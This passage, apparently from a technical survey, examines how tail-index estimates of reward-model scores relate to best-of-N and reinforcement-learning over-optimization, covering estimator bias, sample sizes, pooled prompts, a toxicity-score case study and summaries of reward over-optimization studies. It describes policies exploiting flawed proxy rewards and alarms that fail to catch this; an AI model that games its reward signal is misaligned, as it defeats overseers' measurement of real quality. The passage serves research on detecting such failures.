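logit r − logit v = log(r/v) + log[(1 − v)/(1 − r)].

Averaging this over the top scores gives an average logit exceedance exactly equal to the ordinary Hill estimate plus κ̂. Near the ceiling, the Hill estimate is negligible, so κ̂ is almost equal to the average logit exceedance.

Suppose the logit of the score is utility plus an independent error. Because the tail is exponential, the utility of the best-of-N response then levels off as N grows, and a larger κ lowers the plateau. If half of all responses are correct and being correct raises the logit by 1, accuracy levels off at 73% when κ = 1 and at 55% when κ = 5. A large κ would then be a reason to expect little improvement from a larger N, but it would not predict a decline.

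Zhou recommends the logit scale for classifiers that output probabilities, but doesn't claim that it is the only suitable transform or the best one. It brought the estimates for the toxicity scores close to zero. But it can't restore differences that clipping or rounding has removed. In the 16-bit format bfloat16, the largest number below 1 is 255/256, whose logit is about 5.5. Any higher logit comes back as either 5.5 or infinity. Saving the raw output before the sigmoid is safer.

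### Three outcomes with the same index

Unbounded reward-model scores often seem to belong to the Gumbel domain, where ξ is zero. In *Sample, Don't Search*, Faria and Smith (2025) found that the scores of many independent responses to the same prompt looked like a mixture of two normal distributions in all three reward models they used. They suspect this happens because training on comparisons separates preferred responses from rejected ones. Any mixture of two normal distributions has ξ = 0. However, their published histograms each contain 1,024 responses, so only about one response per prompt lies above the 99.9th percentile, and a rare group of responses with a heavier tail could easily go unnoticed.

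Even a correct tail-index estimate of zero doesn't show that more optimization is safe. Gaussian, Laplace and log-normal errors all have an index of zero, but under the hazard-slope theorem of Gui and colleagues, Gaussian errors lead to improvement, Laplace errors to a plateau, and log-normal errors to a return to the average.

When error and utility are dependent, a fourth outcome is possible, in which utility ends below its starting average. This happens in the earlier mixture of correct and incorrect responses, with standard deviations of 1 and 1.4.

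### Slow convergence to zero

Even when the true index is zero, a finite sample rarely gives an estimate of exactly zero, partly because of sampling noise and partly because the tail above a finite threshold can appear to have a different index. The *Mills ratio* of a distribution at a threshold u, written m(u), is the probability of exceeding u divided by the density at u. For a generalized Pareto distribution, the ratio at an exceedance of y is σ + ξy, which has slope ξ. For any other smooth distribution, the slope of the Mills ratio at u gives a *local shape*, the index that the tail appears to have just above u. The hazard function is the reciprocal of the Mills ratio, and *An entropic view of Pickands' theorem* (2008) notes that whether a distribution belongs to the Gumbel domain depends on a condition on the hazard function's derivative.

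For standard normal scores, the local shape is

u·m(u) − 1.

At the 95th percentile, u is 1.645 and m(u) is 0.485, so the normal distribution's local shape is −0.20. The log-normal case in the table is the exponential of a standard normal variable. Its local shape exceeds the normal's by exactly m(u), where u is the standard normal value at the same percentile.

| Error distribution | Local shape at the 95th percentile | At the 99th | At the 99.9th | Limit | Best-of-N at very large N |
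|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | −0.20 | −0.13 | −0.08 | 0 | Approaches maximum utility |
| Laplace | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Levels off |
| Log-normal | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0 | Returns to the original average |

The Gaussian value reaches −0.01 only at nearly ten standard deviations above the mean, which fewer than one response in 10²² exceeds. A fitted value is somewhat closer to zero because the fit uses all the exceedances, not just those right above the threshold. Matching the mean and variance of the exceedances gives −0.13 with the threshold at the 95th percentile and −0.09 at the 99th. The fit at the 95th percentile also implies a maximum score about 5.2 standard deviations above the mean, although a normal distribution has no maximum.

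The direction of the bias depends on how quickly the tail falls. Henriques-Rodrigues and colleagues report that, for a broad family of distributions in the Gumbel domain, tails lighter than exponential resemble the Weibull domain at finite thresholds, and heavier tails resemble the Fréchet domain. An estimate that differs from the limiting value can therefore still be informative. At the 95th percentile, a value of −0.2 may indicate Gaussian errors and a value of 0.3 may indicate heavier-tailed ones, but the two estimates converge as the threshold rises.

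The hint is not reliable. A log-normal distribution whose underlying normal variable has a standard deviation of 0.42 has a local shape between −0.03 and 0.04 from the 90th percentile to the 99.9th, so its errors would look like Laplace errors even in a very large sample. The mixture with standard deviations of 1 and 1.4 has a local shape of −0.20 at the 95th percentile and −0.11 at the 99th, almost the same as a single normal distribution. A monitor that treated negative values as a sign of harmless Gaussian errors would approve a reward model that eventually selects wrong answers.

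Sigmoid scores are harder still to interpret. If a score s has logit t, the local shape on the probability scale equals

(local shape on the logit scale) + (1 − 2s)·m(t),

where m is the Mills ratio of the logits. The extra term is positive when s is below 0.5 and negative when s is above it. Suppose the logits are normal with mean −6 and standard deviation 2, as they might be for a classifier that looks for a rare fault. The local shape of the probabilities is 0.65 at the 95th percentile, 0.31 at the 99th, −0.14 at the 99.9th and −0.37 at the 99.99th, although its limit is zero. The same classifier can therefore seem to have a power-law tail or a hard ceiling, depending on the threshold.

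### Can other measures separate the Gumbel cases?

Gui and colleagues suggest plotting the logarithm of the fraction of incorrect responses that score above each level. If errors are independent of correctness, incorrect responses differ in score only through their errors, so the plot shows the tail of the error distribution. The curve keeps getting steeper for light tails such as the Gaussian, becomes a straight line for Laplace errors, and flattens for log-normal or power-law errors. At the 95th, 99th and 99.9th percentiles, the steepness is 2.1, 2.7 and 3.4 for standard Gaussian errors, 1 at all three for Laplace errors of scale 1, and 0.40, 0.26 and 0.15 for the log-normal errors in the table.

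The steepness is 1/m(u), so its changes give the same information as the local shape, and the log-normal errors that resembled Laplace errors would be hard to recognize here too. But the level of the steepness is also useful, and ξ doesn't measure it. If correct responses score Δ higher on average and errors are independent of correctness, selecting from a stretch of the tail with steepness h multiplies the odds of a correct answer by roughly e^(hΔ). For those log-normal errors, the steepness falls from 2.5 at the 95th percentile to 1.6 at the top millionth, so selection would still help at any ordinary N, even though utility returns to its average in the limit. An operator planning for N = 1,000 needs to know the steepness around the top thousandth more than the eventual class of the tail.

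Under the independent-error model with bounded utility, the scores of all responses have the same limiting steepness as the errors, so in principle this measure needs no labels. In practice, measuring Δ and checking independence require labels, but only for responses with scores near the top, because changing the total number of incorrect responses shifts the logarithmic curve up or down without changing its steepness. Plotting correct responses as well provides a check. In the mixture example, the curves at a score of 4 have a steepness of 3.3 for correct responses and 2.3 for incorrect ones. The incorrect responses are thinning out more slowly, so they can outnumber the correct ones at higher scores.

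The *Weibull-tail coefficient*, θ, is meant to classify light tails more directly. Despite its name, it describes distributions in the Gumbel domain, specifically those for which −log P(S > x) grows roughly like x^(1/θ). *Estimation of the Weibull tail-coefficient with linear combination of upper order statistics* (2011) gives θ = 1/2 for the normal distribution and θ = 1 for the gamma and logistic distributions. If the errors have regular densities, best-of-N approaches maximum utility when θ is below 1 and returns to average utility when θ is above 1. When θ equals 1, utility usually plateaus, although slowly changing factors in the tail can push it toward the maximum or back to the average. The log-normal distribution falls outside the family, and its estimates of θ grow without limit as the threshold rises.

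Gardes and Girard (2011), in *Comparison of Weibull tail-coefficient estimators*, study estimators that rescale the Hill estimate H. The simplest is

θ̂ = H × log(n/k),

where k of the n scores form the tail. It works because the score exceeded by a fraction p of responses grows like (log(1/p))^θ. The logarithms of the ratios between the top scores and the threshold therefore average about θ/log(n/k), and multiplying by log(n/k) recovers θ.

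Applied to the top 5% of a very large sample, this formula estimates θ as 0.64 for standard normal scores (true value 0.5) and 0.79 for exponential scores (true value 1). A different rescaling gives exactly 1 for the exponential scores but 0.81 for the normal ones. In simulations with 500 observations, Gardes and Girard found that the simple formula did best for the absolute values of normal data but worst for one of their gamma distributions. The best formula therefore depends on the kind of tail the analyst is trying to identify.

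More data improves the estimate only slowly. Gardes and Girard show that, for distributions such as the normal and gamma, the best number of tail scores to use grows roughly as the square of log n, so going from 10,000 scores to a million justifies using only about twice as many. Like the Hill estimator, the estimate also depends on where zero is set, which is arbitrary. For example, adding 10 to every standard normal score lowers θ̂ from 0.64 to 0.10. Centring the scores on their median removes the dependence on the original offset, but the median is also an arbitrary choice of zero.

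In the mixture example, both groups of scores have θ = 1/2 and differ only in spread, so an auditor who knew θ exactly would still miss the danger. To detect the difference in spread, the auditor needs labels on high-scoring responses, and can also average those labels to see how good the top responses are. The steepness of the two curves is then useful mainly for predicting what happens slightly beyond the labelled range.

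## How large are the errors at realistic sample sizes?

Two batches of responses from the same model, scored by the same reward model, will give different estimates of the tail index ξ. The size of the difference depends on k, the number of scores above the threshold, which is usually a small fraction of the number of responses. Most estimators are also biased, and averaging over many batches does not remove the bias.

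### Random error

For an exact power law, the Hill estimate averages k independent exponential variables whose mean and standard deviation are both ξ, so its standard error is ξ/√k. A maximum-likelihood fit of the generalized Pareto distribution has a standard error of about (1 + ξ)/√k when ξ is above −1/2. With ξ = 0.2 and k = 100 exceedances, the standard error is 0.02 for the Hill estimate and about 0.12 for the generalized Pareto fit. The Hill estimator looks more precise because it estimates only one parameter. To do so, it assumes an exact power law measured from the correct zero, which is rarely justified for reward scores.

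The table shows both formulas applied to a single set of N responses. The Pareto columns use the top 5% of scores and assume a true ξ of zero, and the Hill columns use the top √N scores.

| Responses (N) | Scores in the top 5% | Standard error, Pareto fit | Range of 95% of estimates | Scores in the top √N | Relative error, Hill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 3 | too few to fit | – | 8 | 35% |
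| 512 | 26 | 0.20 | −0.38 to 0.38 | 23 | 21% |
| 1,024 | 51 | 0.14 | −0.27 to 0.27 | 32 | 18% |
| 8,192 | 410 | 0.05 | −0.10 to 0.10 | 91 | 10% |
| 30,000 | 1,500 | 0.03 | −0.05 to 0.05 | 173 | 8% |

With 512 responses and a true ξ of zero, an alarm set to trigger when the estimated ξ exceeds 0.2 would go off wrongly about 15% of the time. Cutting that to 1% takes about 135 exceedances, or 2,700 responses. At the 95th percentile, the local shape is −0.20 for normal scores and 0 for exponential scores, a gap of only one standard error at 512 responses. A sample of that size therefore can't reliably distinguish errors that allow steady improvement from errors that lead to a plateau.

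The problem is worse for methods that estimate a tail for every prompt, as Hsu and colleagues do. Suppose κ, their index for the gaps below the maximum score, is truly 1 for every prompt, and the method uses the top 8 of 64 responses. For 95% of prompts, the estimate then falls between 0.43 and 1.80. About one prompt in 20 gets an estimate below half the true value, and about one in 100 gets an estimate more than double it. Hsu and colleagues' selection rule would treat these prompts differently even though their tails are identical.

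Someone who mainly fears missing a heavy tail cares more about estimates that are too low. Gösgens, van Parys and Zwart (2026), in *Large and Moderate Deviations for Conservative Tail-Index Estimation*, show that the chance of a Hill estimate below (1 − θ)ξ shrinks roughly like e^(−k·f(θ)), where

f(θ) = −θ − log(1 − θ).

If the tail follows an exact power law, an estimate of ξ from about 200 tail scores has less than a 1% chance of being more than a fifth too low. An operator can then divide the estimate by 0.8 and be nearly sure that the result is not too low. However, the result typically overstates ξ by a quarter, which produces more false alarms. Gösgens and colleagues prove that, in large samples, no other estimator that uses the same top scores and does not depend on their unit of measurement protects equally well against understating ξ with less bias.

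### Bias from a tail that is not yet a power law

Most heavy-tailed distributions approach a power law only gradually. The *second-order condition* describes how quickly they do so, and it leads to an approximation for the Hill estimate:

H ≈ ξ + A(n/k)/(1 − ρ) + random error of size ξ/√k.

Here n is the total number of scores, so n/k is 20 when the tail is the top 5%. The function A measures how far the tail at that depth departs from a power law. It shrinks roughly like (n/k)^ρ, where ρ is zero or negative. The closer ρ is to zero, the more slowly the bias shrinks as n/k grows.

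For a Student-t distribution with ν degrees of freedom, ρ = −2/ν. Moving the threshold from the top 5% to the top 0.5% divides the bias by about 4.6 when ν = 3 but only by about 1.6 when ν = 10. In both cases, the random error roughly triples because only a tenth as many exceedances remain. When ρ is zero, the bias shrinks more slowly than any power of n/k. *Bias Reduced Peaks over Threshold Tail Estimation* (2018) reports that even estimators designed to reduce bias still have a large bias in that case.

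If the tail is always the top 5% of scores, collecting more responses reduces the random error but not the bias, so the confidence interval narrows around the wrong value. *On Asymptotic Properties of the Separating Hill Estimator* (2015) compares the bias with the random error using the product √k·A(n/k), where n is the number of responses and k is the number in the tail. The bias becomes negligible relative to the random error only if this product tends to zero.

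Generalized Pareto fits are also biased, because maximum-likelihood estimates tend to follow the local shape at the threshold (Belzile and Davison, 2020, *Improved inference on risk measures for univariate extremes*).

### What simulations show

van Zyl (2012), in *Estimation of the shape parameter of a generalized Pareto distribution*, tested several estimators on Student-t data, for which the true index is known. Each estimate used the 100 largest observations, and each row of the table summarizes 1,000 simulated samples. The typical error is the square root of the average squared error, so it includes both noise and bias.

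| True ξ | Sample size | Average Hill estimate | Typical error, Hill | Average maximum-likelihood estimate | Typical error, maximum likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.97 | 0.20 |
| 0.33 | 1,000 | 0.41 | 0.08 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| 0.20 | 1,000 | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| 0.20 | 5,000 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

At ξ = 0.2 and a sample size of 1,000, the formula ξ/√k gives a standard error of 0.02 for the Hill estimator, but the bias is six times as large. The Hill estimator tends to overestimate ξ, while maximum likelihood tends to underestimate it. An alarm set at 0.25 should not go off here, but the Hill estimator would trigger it almost every time and maximum likelihood about one time in eight. The Hill estimator does well in the other rows partly because Student-t data have a natural zero, which reward scores lack.

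Maximum likelihood estimates of ξ are biased in small samples even when the threshold introduces no error. Giles, Feng and Godwin (2011), in *Bias-Corrected Maximum Likelihood Estimation of the Parameters of the Generalized Pareto Distribution*, simulated exceedances that followed the generalized Pareto distribution exactly, drawing 50,000 samples for each setting. With 50 exceedances, the estimates averaged 0.05 to 0.07 too low for every ξ they tried between −0.2 and 0.4. The bias roughly halved each time the number of exceedances doubled, and it was below 0.01 with 500. Belzile and Davison found that, with 20 to 50 exceedances, the errors are also strongly skewed towards low values, so an interval of plus or minus two standard errors describes them badly.

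If an alarm is triggered by high values, a downward bias makes it miss warnings. The bias can be corrected, but the noise remains. With ξ = 0.1 and 50 exceedances, the large-sample formula predicts an error of 0.16, while maximum likelihood gave an average estimate of 0.04 with a typical error of 0.19. The analytic correction of Giles and colleagues raised the average to 0.10 but reduced the typical error only to 0.17. In van Zyl's simulations, probability-weighted moments also had a typical error of 0.17. A two-step method, which uses a first fit to turn the exceedances into approximate power-law data and then applies the Hill formula, cut the error to 0.11 at ξ = 0.1 but made almost no difference at ξ = 0.5. These simulations covered only positive values of ξ.

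These corrections can change the sign of an estimate. Giles and colleagues changed a published estimate from −0.03 to 0.13 for 87 observations of Dutch rainfall. Their formula breaks down as ξ approaches −1/3, so they apply it only to estimates of at least −0.2. Normal scores have a local shape of about −0.2 at the 95th percentile, so many fits to reward scores could not be corrected this way.

*Tail index estimates in small samples* corrects the Hill estimator by taking a weighted average over many thresholds. It concludes that overlooking such errors had probably led many published studies of financial returns to overstate how heavy the tails were.

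### Pooling prompts

Combining the scores of many prompts gives more exceedances. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) drew 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. The top 5% for one prompt contains 30 scores, which would give a standard error of 0.18 at ξ = 0. Pooling all the prompts would give 30,000 exceedances and, assuming all the scores come from one distribution, a standard error of 0.006.

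Training on comparisons does not put scores for different prompts on a common scale. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, measured how this affects selecting the top 30% of responses from a pool of many prompts. For six reward models, they subtracted from each score the average score of separate responses to the same prompt. This left every ranking within a prompt unchanged but replaced between 23% and 50% of the selected responses. A pooled tail can therefore contain quite different responses before and after centring. The new selections had lower human ratings, so the prompt averages carried information about quality. But best-of-N compares responses only within a prompt, so an estimate meant to predict its behaviour should not depend on differences between prompts.

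Centring does not remove differences in spread between prompts, and these differences can make light tails look heavy. Suppose each prompt's scores are normal with mean zero, but the variance differs between prompts. If the inverse of the variance follows a gamma distribution with shape and rate both equal to ν/2, the pooled scores follow a Student-t distribution with ν degrees of freedom. *High-Dimensional Bayesian Regularised Regression with the BayesReg Package* (2016) uses this identity to model outliers. The pooled scores then have ξ = 1/ν, although no single prompt's scores have a heavy tail.

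The differences in spread between prompts need not be extreme to make the pool's tail heavier than each prompt's. With ν = 4, the middle 80% of prompts have standard deviations between 0.72 and 1.94, and the pool has ξ = 0.25. At the 95th percentile, the local shape is 0.11 for the pool and −0.20 for each prompt on its own. A larger pool would make the false reading look more certain without correcting it.

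Strictly, this example needs infinitely many prompts because, as *Extraction of informative statistical features in the problem of forecasting time series* (2026) notes, any finite mixture of normal distributions has a light tail. The pooled scores can still look heavy-tailed at practical thresholds. If scores have a standard deviation of 1 on 90% of prompts and 3 on the rest, the local shape is 0.25 at the 95th percentile and −0.09 at the 99th.

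Dividing each prompt's scores by their standard deviation, a seemingly natural remedy, may amplify noise. GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm for language models, divides scores this way during training. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) shows that the division gives extra weight to prompts whose rewards are close together, where noise may account for most of the differences. Removing the division improved results with a learned reward model.

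Dividing by each prompt's standard deviation also distorts tail estimates, because a small sample gives only a rough standard deviation. If each prompt has four responses with normal scores, the standardized scores are exactly uniform between −1.5 and 1.5, so ξ = −1 instead of 0. With 16 responses, no standardized score can exceed 3.75, however extreme the original score was. Taking the mean and standard deviation from separate reference responses removes this limit but makes the tail look heavier than it is. With 12 reference responses per prompt, normal scores become Student-t scores with 11 degrees of freedom, apart from a constant factor, and ξ rises from 0 to 0.09.

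A safer approach is to estimate ξ for each prompt and average the estimates. With 1,000 prompts and 30 exceedances each, the random error again falls to about 0.006. Averaging does not reduce the bias, which would be around −0.1 for maximum likelihood with 30 exceedances, so this approach needs an estimator with little bias. The average can also be close to zero even when the prompts that matter most have heavy tails. If 20 of 1,000 prompts had ξ = 0.5 and the others had ξ = 0, the average would be 0.01.

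### Repeated prompts and other dependence

The standard-error formulas assume independent scores. If an auditor draws 64 responses to each of 100 prompts, the top 5% of the pool contains 320 scores. If most of those scores come from ten prompts, a fresh set of prompts could produce a very different tail. Resampling individual responses to get a confidence interval would miss this source of error. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski resample whole prompts and repeat the selection in each resample, and an auditor could do the same for a tail index.

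Duplicate responses have a similar effect. If every distinct response appears four times, 26 exceedances contain only six or seven distinct scores, and the true standard error is double what the formula gives. Scores from successive training steps may also be related. *Some aspects of extreme value theory under serial dependence* (2007) describes a class of time series for which the Hill estimator's errors are still approximately normal, but their variance depends on the detailed pattern of dependence and can't be calculated from the size of the clusters of extreme values alone. Repeated testing over time adds more false alarms.

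### A test on toxicity scores

Zhou studied how these errors affect a realistic evaluation of language models. Four open models, with 3 to 12 billion parameters, each completed up to 30,000 prompts from the public RealToxicityPrompts collection. The Detoxify classifier then scored each completion by its probability of being toxic, so the upper tail contained the worst outputs. The study did not involve a reward model or any optimization.

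To find out whether ξ could separate models that were otherwise similar, Zhou fixed five checks for any pair of models before the main runs:

1. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in average score lies within ±0.10 on the logit scale.
2. The interval for the difference in the average of the worst tenth of scores lies within ±0.20.
3. Each model has at least 500 exceedances.
4. An Anderson–Darling test does not reject the generalized Pareto fit for either model.
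5. Moving the threshold by two percentile points in either direction changes each estimate of ξ by less than 0.05.

A pair that passed all five counted as positive only if its two estimates of ξ differed by more than 0.10 and their confidence intervals did not overlap.

The required sample size follows from the standard error. For a test at the 5% level to detect a true difference of Δ with 80% probability, each group needs about

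15.7 × (1 + ξ)²/Δ²

exceedances. The table from Zhou takes ξ = 0 and a threshold at the 95th percentile.

| True difference in ξ | Exceedances per group | Responses per group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6,280 | 125,600 |
| 0.07 | 3,204 | 64,080 |
| 0.10 | 1,570 | 31,400 |
| 0.20 | 393 | 7,860 |

These are minimum figures. In simulations with a true difference of 0.10, the full rule accepted the difference at most about 46% of the time, because about half of the estimated differences fell below the cutoff of 0.10. With a true difference of 0.15 and 1,500 exceedances, it accepted the difference 90% of the time. With no true difference, it gave a false positive in at most 4% of trials.

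The checks ruled out three false positives. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, Zhou added random noise to one model's internal representation of the prompt, and the estimate of ξ rose from 0.69 to 0.97. With 100 exceedances per estimate, the standard-error formula gives about 0.26 for the difference, nearly as large as the observed 0.28. With 30,000 prompts, the difference shrank to 0.009.

Another false positive came from the scale of the scores. At the 95th percentile, the tail-index estimates for the toxicity probabilities ranged from 0.91 to 1.21 across the four models. An index above 1 implies an infinite average, which is impossible for a score that cannot exceed 1. The Anderson–Darling test rejected three of the four fits. After a logit transform, the estimates at the 99th percentile ranged from −0.18 to 0.00, and all four fits passed the test.

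The remaining false positive depended on the threshold. Zhou compared all six pairs of models on the logit scale at five thresholds. One pair passed the first four checks and showed a clear difference of 0.139, but only at the 97th percentile. The pair failed the stability check. Across a wider range of thresholds, each model's estimates had a standard deviation between 0.11 and 0.19. Sampling noise alone should have been below 0.05 throughout that range, so a single generalized Pareto distribution probably did not describe these tails.

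Zhou concluded from little evidence that tail shape did not distinguish the models. Only one of the six pairs was similar enough in both averages to count. Its estimates differed by 0.095 at the 99th percentile, just under the cutoff, and the intervals overlapped. Zhou chose the 99th-percentile threshold after seeing the data, and it leaves only about 300 of 30,000 scores, fewer than the study's own minimum of 500. With 300 scores above the threshold per model, a test can reliably detect only differences of about 0.23 or more, so Zhou could easily have missed a smaller one.

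A second method, which scored each completion by its improbability under another language model, failed for a different reason. These scores have no upper limit, but the Anderson–Darling test rejected the fit for every model at all three thresholds Zhou reported. The highest scores came from fragments of computer code, website boilerplate and other odd text, so the tail mixed several kinds of output. A reward model's highest scores could also come from several kinds of output.

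The study covers one set of prompts, and neither scoring method produced a difference that passed every check. Zhou acknowledges that an analyst could turn a near miss into a positive result by changing the transform and then the threshold. On simulated data, the acceptance rule can detect a real difference in tail shape, but nobody has yet shown that the full protocol can do so on scores from a language model.

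## What have studies of reward models found about tails and over-optimization?

Some studies optimize against a reward model and record when true utility starts to fall, while others examine the upper tail of a reward model's scores. Few do both with the same reward model, so much of the connection between tail shape and over-optimization has to be inferred.

### The founding study

Gao and colleagues studied how far one can optimize against a learned reward model before the optimization does harm. Collecting enough human labels would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labelers. For each of 100,000 pairs of responses, the response with the higher gold score was labeled as preferred. The proxy reward models trained on these labels had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. In the main experiments, the model that generated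 the responses had 1.2 billion parameters.

They measured optimization by d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and set the average gold score of that policy to zero and the variance of the gold scores to one. Two formulas described how the gold score R changed:

- best-of-N: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Roughly, α measures how fast optimization helps at first, and β measures how strongly the harm builds up. Gao and colleagues chose the formulas because they fit the data, without deriving them from a theory of errors. However, the best-of-N formula, which they chose using data up to N = 1,000, correctly predicted the results up to N = 60,000.

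The paper shows its coefficients only in graphs, so this example uses round numbers, α = 0.8 and β = 0.2. The best-of-N curve then peaks at d = α/(2β) = 2, where the gold score is α²/(4β) = 0.8 standard deviations above its starting value. The KL divergence at the peak is 4, which corresponds to N ≈ 147.

| N | KL divergence | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.67 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 0.80 |
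| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.76 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.53 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 4.00 | 0 |

The peak is very flat. Any N from about 30 to 1,080 gives at least 95% of the maximum, so on a curve like this a warning could come at several times the best N with little loss.

The curve for reinforcement learning peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), which is far more sensitive to the coefficients than the best-of-N peak. If α/β is 3, the peak comes at a KL divergence of about 55. Raising the ratio by 10% moves it to about 99, whereas the same change moves the best-of-N peak by only 21%. An operator who fitted the formula early in training would need very accurate estimates of α and β to know when to stop.

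Larger reward models gave higher peaks. Both best-of-N coefficients changed smoothly with the logarithm of the reward model's size, while for reinforcement learning α stayed almost constant and only β changed. The amount of training data also mattered, but its effect was less regular. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons did not help, but training on 8,000 different comparisons did.

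Gao and colleagues also found that a policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than the smaller policy, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. A KL penalty brought no measurable benefit beyond stopping early. At any given KL divergence, the penalized runs had higher proxy scores but no better gold scores. They warn that the result for the KL penalty may depend heavily on the training settings.

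These smooth curves are averages over many prompts, and single prompts can behave quite differently. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the smallest reward model discussed in detail (12 million parameters) chose "A sponge" at N = 10, which had a gold score of 0.48. At N = 100 it chose an answer about a tornado, with a gold score of −0.34, and at N = 30,000 one about a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55. The chosen answer's proxy score rose at each step.

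### What the curves reveal about error tails

A falling gold score rules out the simplest model of error. Gao and colleagues show that if utility and error are independent and both normal, the expected utility of a response with proxy score s is

E[R] + (s − E[S]) × Var(R)/(Var(R) + Var(ε)).

With equal variances, half of every extra point of proxy score is a real gain in utility, however high the score. Utility would then never fall, so at least one of the assumptions must be wrong. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mostly to how the reward model scores unfamiliar responses. For instance, if longer answers were always better in its training data, it may keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

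Heavy-tailed errors could produce much the same curve near the peak. When a best-of-N curve of the form d(α − βd) is given the same starting point and peak as the earlier example of independent Student-t errors, the two also match at N = 100, where 66% of selected answers are correct. At larger N, the fitted curve falls faster, to 50% at N = 1,000 and 10% at N = 100,000, compared with 58% and 52% in the example. Independent errors can't lower average utility below its starting point, while the formula eventually falls below it. The formula's success up to N = 60,000 is therefore some evidence against independent power-law errors, at least for reward models whose peak came early.

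The proxy scores are more informative about tails, because under best-of-N their average is the average maximum of N draws. Between N = 1,000 and N = 60,000, d grows by 30%, while the average maximum (measured from the mean) grows by about 31% for normal scores and about 63% for exponential scores, and more than doubles for a power law with ξ = 0.2. Plotted against d, the average maximum should therefore follow almost a straight line for normal scores and curve upwards for scores with heavier tails.

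Gao and colleagues found that the best-of-N proxy scores curved slightly downwards. They couldn't find a formula that fitted well, but under both methods the proxy scores seemed eventually to grow in rough proportion to d. This pattern suggests a light tail. They could still have missed a rare group of high-scoring responses, and averaging over prompts could have hidden a few prompts with heavier tails, but a power law common to most prompts should have been easy to see.

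### Newer reward models and training methods

Over-optimization also occurs without a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) studied methods such as direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. They found that quality again rose and then fell.

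Of the later studies, the one by Aouad and colleagues is closest to the original design. It used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. The earlier study had left the effect of the amount of preference data unclear, so Aouad and colleagues varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000. For each proxy, they found the N, up to 8,192, that gave the highest average gold score on 128 new prompts.

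The gain at that peak grew linearly with √(log M), so going from 600 comparisons to about 10,000 helps as much as going from 10,000 to 300,000. For the smallest proxies, this fit had an R² of 0.992, compared with 0.990 for log M, 0.803 for √M and 0.571 for M. The first two are too close to tell apart, but √(log M) fitted better than log M for the larger proxies. The pattern also held when noise made a third of the labels differ from the gold model's preference, and in a simulated form of KL-penalized training.

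Their theory explains a limit on optimization without any heavy tails. It treats the gold scores of possible responses as independent normal draws with standard deviation σ. Data from M comparisons cover at most 2M responses, and the rest look average as far as the data can tell. If a fraction p of responses is relevant to a given prompt, the gain can't exceed

σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where K is the allowed KL divergence. With M = 300,000 and p = 1%, for example, nothing beyond a KL divergence of about 8.7 can raise this ceiling. The operator has simply run out of information about which responses are good. This accounts for a plateau. A decline requires the proxy to be wrong in some further way.

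Generative reward models raise a problem for any tail-based alarm. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) used language models as judges that read two stories and name the better one. They trained a 32-billion-parameter gold judge on Reddit votes, then used its verdicts to train proxy judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. In each round of training, the policy wrote two stories for a prompt, a proxy judge chose one, and DPO made the chosen story more likely. The gold judge compared stories from different stages of training, and these comparisons were used to give each stage an Elo rating, as in chess.

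Ratings under the gold judge often rose and then fell. With a 4-billion-parameter judge that reasoned in writing before each verdict, the policy peaked at 803 and fell to 501 by step 460. On the usual Elo scale, the policy at its peak would win about 85% of comparisons with the later version. Across eight matched settings, the average drop from peak to finish was 130 points with reasoning judges and 60 with judges that gave only a verdict. Those averages somewhat overstate the harm, since the highest of nearly 50 noisy ratings will usually exceed the last one even if quality is constant.

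The judge picks one of two stories each time, so its verdicts have no upper tail and its errors can't be enormous. Over-optimization evidently can happen without extreme scores, and an operator who trains this way has no score distribution to monitor.

Other results from Raychev and colleagues qualify the earlier study:

- With a reasoning judge, larger policies declined sooner. The policy with 8 billion parameters peaked around step 130, the one with 4 billion around step 320, and smaller ones near the end. Gao and colleagues compared peaks by KL divergence rather than training steps, so the results conflict only if the larger policies did not move further per step.
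- Weakening the pull towards the starting policy generally helped. As β fell from 0.1 to 0.002, the peak gold rating rose from 357 to 1,122, although a β of 0.02 did slightly better than 0.01. This fits the idea that a penalty mainly acts like stopping early, in this case too early.
- Accuracy on a fixed test set was a poor guide to training. Reasoning judges agreed more often with the gold judge at every size, yet verdict-only judges produced the higher peak in seven of the eight settings. One judge taken from partway through its training, with 79.2% accuracy, trained a better policy than a later version with 82.3%.

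The last of these also weakens the case for using rank accuracy as a warning during training, although rank accuracy had predicted best-of-N results well. But the gold judge is also a learned verdict-only model, and may favour policies trained by similar judges. When a different, much larger model compared stories from two of the settings, it preferred those from policies trained by verdict-only judges in only 42 of 80 cases.

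### Direct measurements of score tails

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and a model based on Pythia 1.4B. They scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens with each model. They also had Llama 7B-chat write 16,000 shorter texts, each starting from five random tokens, and scored these with Starling.

Besides Hill plots, they drew quantile plots, which set the sorted scores against the values expected under a reference distribution. If the reference fits, the points lie on a straight line. With an exponential reference, a heavier tail bends the line upwards and a lighter one downwards.

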